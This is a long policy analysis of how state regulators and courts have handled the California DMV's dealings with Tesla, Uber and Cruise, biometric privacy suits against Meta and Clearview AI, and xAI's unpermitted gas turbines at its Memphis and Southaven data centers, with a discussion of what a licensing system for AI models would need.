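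Tesla obeyed the California DMV's order but is challenging the finding behind it in court. On February 17, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla also discontinued the feature in the United States and Canada, Carscoops (2026) reported. Four days before the announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding. It argues that buyers saw clear warnings, and that the DMV called no customers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). The suit, which Konnath described in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026), appears to be pending in Los Angeles. It isn't an act of defiance, because Tesla obeyed the order in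 the meantime.

Tesla's customers have had more difficulty challenging the company. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a class over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). A single buyer's loss may be too small to justify suing alone. The DMV could act without finding a buyer who had lost money.

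### Why the permit worked

| Company | Start of the dispute | Decisive step by the DMV | Time between | What the company stood to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber | Unpermitted test, December 14, 2016 | Revoked 16 registrations, December 21, 2016 | 7 days | Its San Francisco test |
| Cruise | Crash, October 2, 2023 | Suspended driverless permits, October 24, 2023 | 22 days | All driverless operation in California |
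| Tesla | Advertising from May 2021 | Ruled the advertising unlawful, December 16, 2025 | More than 4½ years | 30 days of car sales in California |

The DMV can stop a driverless car service by letter, whereas the state needed a judge to take the invented chatbot offline. The DMV also doesn't have to prove that a company's cars have injured anyone. It suspended Cruise's testing permit partly because the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved.

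The DMV had to prove its claims against Tesla at a hearing before it could punish the company, so the case moved no faster than a lawsuit. After the DMV won, the threat to Tesla's sales got results in nine weeks.

Self-driving cars are also easy to monitor. Bystanders can film them with their phones, and each car has a license plate that identifies its owner. An official can check whether a company has a permit without learning how its software works, and police can tow a car that shouldn't be on the road.

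Regulators hesitate to use a remedy this severe. By June 2026 the DMV had acted against only two permit holders, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car had hit a center divider and a traffic sign in 2021. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new rules that let the department limit a company's fleet, territory or speed, or keep its cars off the road in bad weather. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. Cruise accepted a similar limit in August 2023, but it could have refused.

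From 2028, companies in California will also face fines of up to $10,000 when their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, so it could easily absorb an occasional fine of that size and should worry more about the threat to its permit.

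### Where the permit falls short

California can't stop a company from moving its tests to another state, as Uber did in 2016. Neighboring Nevada also requires a permit, but in August 2026 it authorized Tesla to run up to 5,000 driverless cars in the county that includes Las Vegas during its first year, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). A company that finds California too strict can therefore build a large business in Nevada, but it can't serve San Francisco from there. Uber gave up little by leaving California because it was only running a test, whereas Waymo would have to abandon a large taxi service.

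The DMV also relies heavily on companies to report their own failures. Until 2026 its rules didn't require companies with deployment permits to report crashes, though they did so anyway. The DMV learned about cars stalled in traffic only from social media and the news. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now report both crashes and stalled cars, and the DMV can demand information about suspected unpermitted operations, according to Inside Global Tech. A company could still leave something out, but the DMV can suspend its permit for misrepresenting safety information alone, so a company that hides a bad crash risks more than it would by reporting it.

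People who think the DMV is too lenient can sue it. Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) reports that the Teamsters union sought to have the rules allowing self-driving trucks repealed in August 2026, days before the state issued its first truck-testing permits. An earlier challenge to Waymo's permission to charge fares failed. A regulator that must grant approvals will spend some of its time defending them.

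### What a permit for AI models would need

No state licenses the release of AI models, though some federal bills would require approval before release. A state that wanted to copy California's system would have to make release without a permit unlawful and define "release". California requires a permit for self-driving cars once they go on public roads. An AI developer can use a model inside the company for months before any customer sees it, and during that time someone could steal the model, or it could do damage on the company's own systems. A permit required only for public release would come too late to prevent either.

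The state would also need a way to decide which models pass. Under the 2026 rules, an ordinary car has to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before its maker can apply to test it without one. Miles are a crude measure, but officials can count them, and the car is tested on roughly what it will later do with passengers. There is no such obvious unit for testing a general-purpose model, because one customer may ask it for a poem and another may ask it to look for flaws in a bank's software.

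California also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. An AI developer could write one for a model, but the agency would need staff who can find flaws in it, and many people with that skill work for developers.

Enforcement would depend on how the developer distributes the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the state could order the company to cut off Californian users, and anyone in California could check whether it had complied by trying to log in. But a developer may instead let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No agency could seize all the copies, so revoking the permit afterwards would achieve little.

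A state would also have more trouble spotting violations by AI developers. Cruise's crash happened on a city street, and another agency could tell the DMV what the company had left out. If a model helps someone plan a crime, the only record may be in the developer's logs. Unless inspectors had access to those logs and to the model itself, the state would have to trust the developer even more than the DMV trusts car companies.

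Permits can also cause delays. Waymo waited six and a half months for its latest approval. Developers often release new models faster than that, so an agency that took as long might finish reviewing a model after its replacement was ready. The agency could exempt minor updates, or let a developer start with a few thousand users and add more as evidence of safety came in. The DMV's new fleet limits work in a similar way, and a developer can restrict access to a model much more easily than Cruise could take half its cars off the road.

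## Clearview AI and Meta: face-recognition suits in Illinois and Texas

Illinois requires a company to get consent from each person whose face it scans, though the company doesn't need a permit. People scanned without consent can sue for an amount set by statute. Such a suit cost Facebook, now called Meta, $650 million. The law has had a more mixed effect on Clearview AI, a startup that copied billions of photographs from the web and had little money to pay claims.

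### The Illinois and Texas laws

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, which took effect in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand, or face. It doesn't cover ordinary photographs, but courts have applied it to faceprints, the measurements software takes from a face in a photograph. Before collecting this data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get written or electronic consent. The company may not sell the data. The legislators reasoned that someone can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint or a face.

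The act gives people a private right of action, under which they can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are greater. A winning plaintiff can also recover legal fees and get an injunction. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a family sue a theme park that had taken a boy's thumbprint, even though there was no evidence that anyone had misused it, as National Law Review notes. A plaintiff therefore has to prove only that the company broke the act's rules.

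Texas has had a similar law since 2009. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* also requires notice and consent, though not in writing. Its maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times the higher Illinois figure. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. A 2023 Texas bill would have let affected individuals sue too, but it didn't become law.

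### How the damages add up

Suppose a photo app has 2 million users in Illinois and sorts their pictures by face without asking for consent. It scans each user's face 50 times. As with California's civil penalties, the most the company could owe depends on what a court counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Negligent ($1,000) | Reckless or intentional ($5,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
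| Each person | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Each scan | $100 billion | $500 billion |

Even if the court counts people rather than scans, $10 billion is twice the record privacy penalty Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. Counting per person, Texas's maximum for the same app would be $50 billion, but the company would owe nothing unless the attorney general chose to sue, whereas in Illinois any one of the 2 million users could start a class action.

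The Illinois Supreme Court adopted the larger count in 2023, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, which had required employees to scan their fingerprints to use its computers. Business Law Today's *That’s a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders* reports that the company warned that damages could exceed $17 billion, with up to 9,500 workers in the class. The court acknowledged the risk of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature, and said that judges could award less than the maximum. *Biggest Illinois Decisions of 2023* (2023) reports that when the court refused to rehear the case, the dissenting justices complained that trial courts had no guidance on how much less to award.

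White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker. The railroad BNSF took its fingerprint case to a jury and lost, and the court entered a $228 million judgment against it. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages alone, and BNSF settled for $75 million. The largest potential damages gave plaintiffs leverage, but companies paid far less.

In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the amendment also applies to cases that were pending when it passed (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). One plaintiff in that case said he had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his claim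 at $7.5 million if each scan counts as a violation. He can now recover at most $5,000 for those scans. Delay thus helped defendants whose cases were still pending when the legislature acted. State judges don't have to follow the federal ruling, and Illinois appellate courts had not addressed the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* was published.

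Damages counted per person can still be enormous for a popular product. Apple faces a class action over the way its Photos app groups pictures by face, and the plaintiffs estimate that the class could include up to 6.5 million people. That would put damages at $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove that Apple broke the law.

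### Meta and Google

Facebook used to suggest names for the people in its users' photographs. Illinois users sued in 2015, saying the company had never obtained their written consent to scan faces. In early 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, then raised the offer to $650 million after the judge questioned whether it was enough. An appeal by objectors delayed payment until 2022. In other Illinois suits, Google settled for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million, according to Hamilton's federal appeals court opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (2026).

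| Case | Filed | Outcome | Amount | Effect on the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois users against Facebook | 2015 | Settled 2020, paid from 2022 | $650 million | Face recognition off unless a user turned it on |
| Texas against Meta | February 2022 | Settled July 2024 | $1.4 billion over five years | None immediately, since Meta had already shut the system down |
| Texas against Google | October 2022 | Settled May 2025 | $1.375 billion, including claims about location tracking and private browsing | None required |

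Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in November 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion people's faceprints. Texas sued three months later, so its suit can't have caused the shutdown, though the Illinois case may have contributed. There is better evidence that the laws affected Meta's later decisions. Reuters reported that Meta excluded Illinois and Texas when it began testing face recognition again in late 2024 to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces.

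Texas's biometric law had been in force for almost 13 years before the attorney general brought the first suit under it, against Meta, in 2022. Huffman and Treas (2022) counted two biometric cases from his office that year. Texas Lawbook's *Texas Emerges as a Leading Force in State Privacy Law Enforcement* describes the Meta settlement as the first under the statute. Until 2022, a company that ignored the law ran almost no risk. If the attorney general's lawyers were busy with other cases, nobody else could sue under it.

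Once Texas sued, it took about two and a half years to get more than twice as much from Meta as the Illinois users had. Texas hired private law firms to help, so a state with a small staff may still be able to bring one very large case, though bringing many is harder. SB 53 also lacks a general private right of action, so most of its enforcement will depend on the priorities of California's attorney general.

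### Clearview's two Illinois settlements

Facebook could ask its users for consent, but Clearview had no practical way to ask most of the people in its database because it had no relationship with them. Clearview's software collects photographs from social media, news sites and other public pages and turns them into faceprints. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. National Law Review puts the database at more than 60 billion images.

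The New York Times revealed Clearview's practices in January 2020, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company in an Illinois court that May. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its use of public photographs, but the judge let the case proceed. Clearview settled in May 2022, accepting a permanent injunction against giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois act. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out of searches, and it agreed not to sell to state and local police in Illinois for five years. The ACLU might not have won the police restriction at trial, because the act exempts contractors working for those agencies.

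Clearview appears to have obeyed. Hamilton writes that its customers once included private companies, but that since the settlement, if not earlier, it has served only government agencies and their contractors.

Other people had filed class actions seeking money, and a federal court combined them. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview couldn't make a large payment, and the mediator, a retired judge, said it couldn't pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. In 2023 the two sides agreed that the class would get the value of a 23% stake in the company if it went public or changed owners. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. The agreement put no new limits on Clearview's business.

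The stake was worth about $52 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of $225 million. That would pay $1,000 each to about 52,000 people, in a state of more than 12 million. *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) describes such settlements as a way to recover something from companies that can't pay a judgment. The advocacy group Public Citizen, representing two objectors, argued that class members might receive nothing and would have to endorse the activity they had sued over.

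A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court vacated that approval on July 13, 2026, because of how the class would divide the settlement. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but no one from the one-share group had represented it in the negotiations. The court found nothing inherently wrong with paying people in equity or letting Clearview continue its business unchanged. The parties can try again, but almost seven years after the first suits, the class has no final settlement.

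### The fines Clearview hasn't paid

European regulators have had even less success. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for unlawfully processing their residents' faces. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company hadn't complied with its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the European Union and called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, saying Clearview had ignored EU regulators. There has been no public sign of payment since.

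Britain's case is different because Clearview has contested it in court. The Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal held in 2023 that the Commissioner lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). No judgment had appeared by early December.

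Clearview argues that it doesn't monitor anyone's behavior itself, and that British law doesn't cover services it provides to foreign police. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company also says an order to delete data could end its business. Appealing a fine isn't defiance, but Clearview would be defying the Italian regulator if it continued to process Italians' faces after being ordered to stop, even if it sincerely believes that Italy has no authority over it.

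Clearview has been much more accommodating at home than abroad. Hamilton writes that when American states passed new biometric privacy laws, the company either extended its opt-out program to their residents or, where necessary, stopped doing business there. Hamilton names California and Virginia among the states whose laws Clearview had adjusted to.

This is probably because an American state can enforce its laws against Clearview, which has its headquarters in New York and sells to American agencies. States must generally honor one another's court judgments, so a plaintiff who wins in Illinois can collect in New York. But American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. Clearview has no office, bank account or customer in Italy, so the Italian regulator has nothing to seize and no sales to block.

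Plaintiffs can't collect much from a company that has no money, even if the courts can reach it. The ACLU got a result from Clearview because it asked for limits on sales, which a company with little money can accept. Meta could pay damages, so the threat of them was enough to make it settle.

The largest American AI developers resemble Meta more than Clearview. They have offices in the United States, paying customers in every state and a great deal of money. A foreign developer that has no American staff or revenue and lets anyone download its models could be as hard for Illinois to reach as Clearview is for Italy.

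Texas has also limited how its biometric law applies to AI. After the Meta settlement, Mondaq's *Billion Dollar Liability* warned that a company might violate the law merely by using biometric data to train an AI system. An amendment in force since January 2026 exempts such training unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. Another exemption covers AI systems for investigating crimes, and Clearview would presumably invoke it if Texas sued.

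### Do these suits punish harmless conduct?

Business groups have criticized the Illinois act. Silverman and Appel (2026), in *The Illinois Challenge*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, call it a "national posterchild for litigation abuse" and say that its private right of action has mainly benefited attorneys. Many defendants have been ordinary employers with fingerprint time clocks. Their workers knew they were scanning their fingers, and often nobody had stolen or sold the data, but a company could still owe $1,000 per person for failing to get a form signed.

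The legislators answered that it is too late to act once someone misuses a faceprint, because victims can't change their faces and may never find out which company leaked the data. A law that required proof of financial loss would let nearly every violator off. The fixed sum also makes it worthwhile for lawyers to bring cases that no single user could afford, so private lawyers help enforce the law, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

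The Facebook settlement doesn't fit the Chamber's description well, because most of the money went to users. Roughly 1.4 million people received nearly $400 each, a modest sum for an injury that most had probably never noticed. The lawyers got $97.5 million, or 15% of the total.

The criticism of the lawyers' choice of remedy is stronger. All eight original representatives of the Clearview class rejected the equity deal, and lead counsel replaced them with four people who would accept it. Some of the original representatives' lawyers had proposed settling for an injunction alone, with the available cash going to legal fees. A coalition of state attorneys general also opposed the deal. Lawyers who take a share of the payout have a reason to prefer money to limits on the company's conduct, and here the money depended on Clearview's continued success.

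The 2024 amendment was a sensible response to the White Castle problem, since it removed the most absurd damages totals and left people able to sue. But it doesn't distinguish between a restaurant with a careless consent form and a company that builds a face-search engine from strangers' photographs. Judges can make that distinction when they decide how much to award, but most of these cases settle first.

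## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A company that builds a large gas-fired power plant needs an air-pollution permit before construction starts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran dozens of gas turbines near Memphis, Tennessee, without such a permit. The turbines powered its Colossus data centers, where it trains and runs its chatbot, Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.

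xAI has run unpermitted turbines for more than a year in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, with the state regulator's written approval. The main challenge has been a private lawsuit. By contrast, California took a week to get Uber's unpermitted cars off the road.

### From 16 turbines to 69

An xAI subsidiary leased a site in southwest Memphis in March 2024 for the first data center, Colossus 1. By August it had 16 turbines there, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed against xAI in federal court. By the end of March 2025 there were 35. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents the NAACP, counted them in aerial photographs. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, but the law center's thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

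Another subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought a site in Southaven in July 2025, about a mile from the second data center, Colossus 2. The first three turbines arrived on August 1. The early Southaven counts are fairly reliable because xAI's consultant emailed them to the state, and aerial and satellite photographs match them. Court filings put the number of turbines at 57 by mid-May 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The number had reached 69 by July.

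| Date | Site | Turbines | Capacity (megawatts) | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 | about 105 | NAACP |
| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 | 421 | Southern Environmental Law Center |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 | 400 | xAI's consultant, aerial photographs |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 | at least 495 | xAI's consultant, aerial and satellite photographs |
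| May 2026 | Southaven | 57 | not given | Court filings |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | not given | xAI's agreement with the state |

The turbines on site may not all be in use. Thermal camera images showed at least nine of the 18 in Southaven running on October 31, 2025. In December, the consultant told the state that nine new turbines would stay off until they had pollution controls.

### The permit and the exemption

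Under the Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants in the air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves a plan, federal courts can enforce it. In Mississippi, the Department of Environmental Quality reviews permit applications and a Permit Board issues the permits. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department does both.

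Where the air officially meets federal standards, a company must get a permit before building anything that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. It has to model the effect on the surrounding air and install the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment. Mississippi also requires construction permits for smaller sources, with 15 listed exceptions.

A permit can greatly reduce a gas plant's emissions. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Mississippi later issued a permit for a permanent 1,200-megawatt plant on the same site, with more than twice the capacity, and capped its nitrogen oxides at 423 tons a year. Per megawatt, the unpermitted turbines could emit almost ten times as much as the permit allows.

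xAI relied on an exception for mobile sources. Federal law treats many portable machines, such as construction equipment and generators on trailers, as "nonroad engines". The manufacturer has to meet emission standards for them, and the operator usually doesn't need a permit. A portable engine generally stops qualifying once it has stayed in one place for more than 12 months. xAI's turbines sat on flatbed trailers, and the company said each would leave within a year.

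The NAACP argues that this exemption never covered turbines of this size. The Clean Air Act counts a machine as stationary if it is subject to the federal standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to stationary turbines that burn fuel above a certain rate, and all 27 exceed it. Under the regulation, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". On that reading, neither the trailers nor the 12-month limit exempts the turbines. Mississippi's list of exceptions doesn't mention temporary use either.

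The turbines also don't look very mobile. The plaintiffs say each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026). xAI laid concrete pads under them. Size alone doesn't settle the legal question, since a large machine can still be portable, but the wording of the turbine regulation is hard for xAI to overcome.

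### What the regulators decided

The Shelby County Health Department initially held that it had no authority over portable turbines that stayed for less than a year. In January 2025 xAI's subsidiary applied for a permit to run 15 turbines at Colossus 1. When the department granted the permit on July 2, turbines had been on the site for almost a year. The permit covers 247 megawatts and limits nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year.

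On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality to say the company believed it was "allowed" to run turbines in Southaven without permits. Four days later, before the first turbine arrived, the department replied in writing that the turbines were exempt if each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months.

In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permit for the permanent plant, with 41 turbines of different models. The permit doesn't cover the temporary turbines. Opponents challenged it, but the Permit Board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

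The state has also set an end date for the temporary turbines. In July the company agreed with the department to remove all 69 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It said the removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). By mid-October it had removed nearly a dozen.

The EPA has been less consistent. In January 2026 it revised its emission standards for new turbines, adding separate limits for temporary ones but still treating them as stationary sources. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* describes the revision as a ruling that such turbines need permits before they can run. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, so it has an interest in that reading. Its page includes thermal drone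 footage of unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the revision.

Six months after issuing the rule, the EPA was helping xAI in court. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that EPA administrator Lee Zeldin backed a Justice Department request to dismiss the NAACP's case.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, much as Illinois lets people sue over face scans. For most claims, citizens must first give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the state or the EPA is already pursuing the violation in court. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they give citizens little financial reason to sue.

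In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center notified xAI that the NAACP intended to sue over the Memphis turbines. The county issued its permit about two weeks later. The NAACP sent a second notice about the Southaven turbines on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14. It is asking the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, require the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties.

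xAI kept adding turbines. On May 6 the NAACP requested a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop them while the case continued. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* says the company had responded to the lawsuit by adding more turbines instead of fixing the violations.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that enforcing federal law is a job for the executive branch, and that the case threatened national security because the military uses Grok. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a declaration that limits on xAI's ability to improve Grok would impair the military's work. Coleman (2026), writing in Lawfare, called this an aggressive new strategy for protecting data centers' electricity supply from citizen suits.

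Chief Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI in October but ruled that it couldn't end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, the department filed a claim asking her to declare that the suit can't continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

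On October 30 Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines aren't mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that citizen suits are constitutional. xAI had pointed to the state's letter, and Brown accepted that Mississippi had "fairly notified" the company of its position but said the court wasn't bound by it (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

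The ruling let the case proceed but didn't order xAI to turn anything off or decide what the company owes. Mississippi hasn't changed its position. The department said that the order didn't bind it because it wasn't a party to the case, and that it would review its policies once the litigation was over, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026).

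The two sides also disagree about whether the turbines have harmed anyone. xAI says the area officially meets federal air standards and that monitoring and modeling show no violations caused by the turbines. The NAACP says several years of monitoring show ozone above the federal limit in both Memphis and DeSoto County, which includes Southaven. Both could be right about the area's status, since an official designation can lag behind the measurements. The law requires a permit before construction so that regulators can examine the likely harm in advance. To prove that xAI lacked a permit, the NAACP doesn't have to show that the turbines made a particular person ill.

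### The penalty compared with the delay

The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is $124,426 a day for each violation. As with California's civil penalties, the total depends on how a court counts violations. The table assumes the maximum penalty for 365 days.

| What counts as one violation | Per day | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole plant | $124,426 | $45 million |
| Each of the NAACP's three legal claims | $373,278 | $136 million |
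| Each of the first 27 turbines | $3.36 million | $1.23 billion |

The last row counts all 27 turbines as present for the whole year, although nine arrived in December 2025. It leaves out the 42 that xAI added later.

What xAI gained is harder to estimate. In October 2026 it told a federal appeals court that an injunction would cause "billions of dollars in financial losses", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Suppose that means $2 billion, the lowest figure the word allows, and that the company would lose it over a year. Then the power is worth

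$2 billion ÷ 365 = about $5.5 million a day,

or 44 times the maximum daily penalty for a single violation. A full year of such penalties would cost xAI as much as eight days without the turbines.

The company was arguing against an injunction, so it had reason to give a large number. Cutting off a service that customers already use also costs more than starting it late. The cost of leaving a finished data center without power provides a rough check. The data center xAI is planning in Southaven will cost $20 billion, Broadband Breakfast reports. If investors expect a 10% return, leaving a $20 billion data center idle for a year costs them $2 billion, which happens to match the first estimate. Colossus 2 may have cost less, and xAI might have found another source of power for it.

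A $45 million penalty wouldn't have made it sensible for xAI to wait. It would have waited at least seven months, from August 2025 until Mississippi approved the permanent plant in March 2026, and then it would have had to build the plant. At $2 billion a year, seven months of power is worth about $1.2 billion. Even if both estimates are ten times too high and the power was worth $200 million a year, seven months of it was worth about $120 million.

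Counting each turbine separately raises the maximum penalty to $1.23 billion, which changes the comparison. But if xAI has an even chance of losing, the expected cost is only about $600 million, and judges seldom impose the maximum. The Clean Air Act requires them to consider a company's good faith and what it gained by breaking the law. The state's letter would help xAI show good faith, but the value of the computing would count against the company.

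An injunction would deprive xAI of computing power. xAI told the appeals court that without the turbines Grok "would effectively cease to function", and that the Southaven facilities also support models from Anthropic and Google. It probably exaggerated, but the Justice Department entered the case because of this threat. A judge may hesitate to cut off a service used by millions of people and the military. By the time she decides, xAI may also have removed most of the turbines under its agreement with the state.

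### What an air permit can do to a data center

A data center is much easier to monitor than an AI model. Anyone with a small plane and a thermal camera can see whether a turbine is running, and a company can't hide or quickly move a building full of chips. The company needs approval from an agency that can refuse before it builds its own large power plant. In theory, this gives a state about as much control over data centers as California has over self-driving cars.

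In practice, xAI could start without a permit because only the company and the regulator had to agree that it was exempt. California's DMV had rejected a similar argument from Uber, but Mississippi's regulator accepted xAI's within four days. A permit requirement doesn't constrain a company much if the agency in charge interprets the exemptions broadly.

xAI could also choose its regulator to some extent. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its power plant is in Mississippi, outside the county health department's authority. The pollution crosses the state line, so people in Memphis breathe it without having a vote in Mississippi. That doesn't prove that xAI chose the site to avoid Tennessee, and it eventually got a permit there too.

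Judge Brown's ruling makes this route riskier because it shows that a federal judge may disregard a state letter like xAI's, though other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* says a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private groups can sue even when a state agency has signed off. If the Justice Department wins, the federal government could shield any company it chooses from these suits, and neighbors would then depend on the regulators who had granted the exemption.

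A developer that can't use temporary turbines has to wait for a permit, connect to the grid, or install cleaner equipment. Waiting delays the project but doesn't usually stop it. Mississippi's permit for the permanent plant took well under a year, and an email between EPA and state employees mentioned a "rush to get this permit finalized". Air permits can force a data center to run on cleaner power, but they are unlikely to keep a company out of a state that wants it there.

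### Gray area or defiance?

xAI asked Mississippi for its view, got a written answer before the first turbine arrived, and kept the state informed as it added more. The county health department had taken a similar view in Memphis. Both governments later approved permanent turbines, and the federal government has argued for xAI in court. Some of the temporary units had modern pollution controls. On these facts xAI operated in a gray area, with officials' consent. No regulator had ordered it to stop.

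The legal question was less open than the letter suggested, because under the turbine regulation a machine on a trailer could already count as stationary. xAI also knew from the fight in Memphis that its approach was controversial. The NAACP says an xAI vice president told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. xAI had 27 turbines in Southaven when the EPA issued its rule in January 2026. It had 69 by July, after receiving the NAACP's notice, a lawsuit and a request for an injunction.

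Mississippi also stood to gain a great deal from the project. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that during the dispute, Musk announced two more data centers at the site, in addition to the planned $20 billion one. The NAACP quotes emails between EPA and state employees that mention a "directive from my upper management" to handle the permanent plant's application quickly. Nobody has shown that the department granted the earlier exemption to win the investment, but a state agency would have found it awkward to shut down the power supply of so large a project.

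The gray-area account fits the early turbines better, because a company that follows its regulator's written advice isn't defying that regulator, even if the exemption was wrong. The 42 turbines xAI added after the EPA's rule are much harder to excuse, though Mississippi was still telling the company it didn't need permits.

The strongest evidence of defiance in Southaven concerns water. Companies there need a permit before construction so that rain doesn't wash debris and chemicals into streams. MZX Tech applied for such permits earlier in 2026, so it could hardly claim that it didn't know about the requirement. In July, state inspectors confirmed that it had already started building on about 30 acres. The allegations are still pending, and the company says it is cooperating.

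Mississippi did act in August, when it sent two notices of violation and said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. SpaceXAI told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, equal to 244 days of penalties at that rate. At $5.5 million a day, the turbines would earn that much in a little over 26 hours.

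## Power, land and tax breaks: what states control at data centers

When Portland resisted Uber, the company needed little more than an app and some drivers to set up across the river. An AI developer can't move a data center that easily, because a large one costs billions of dollars and can use as much electricity as a city. Its owner needs a grid connection, zoning approval, and often water and air permits. The owner also replaces the servers every few years, so a state sales tax exemption on them saves it a great deal. Around 38 to 40 states offer such exemptions, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

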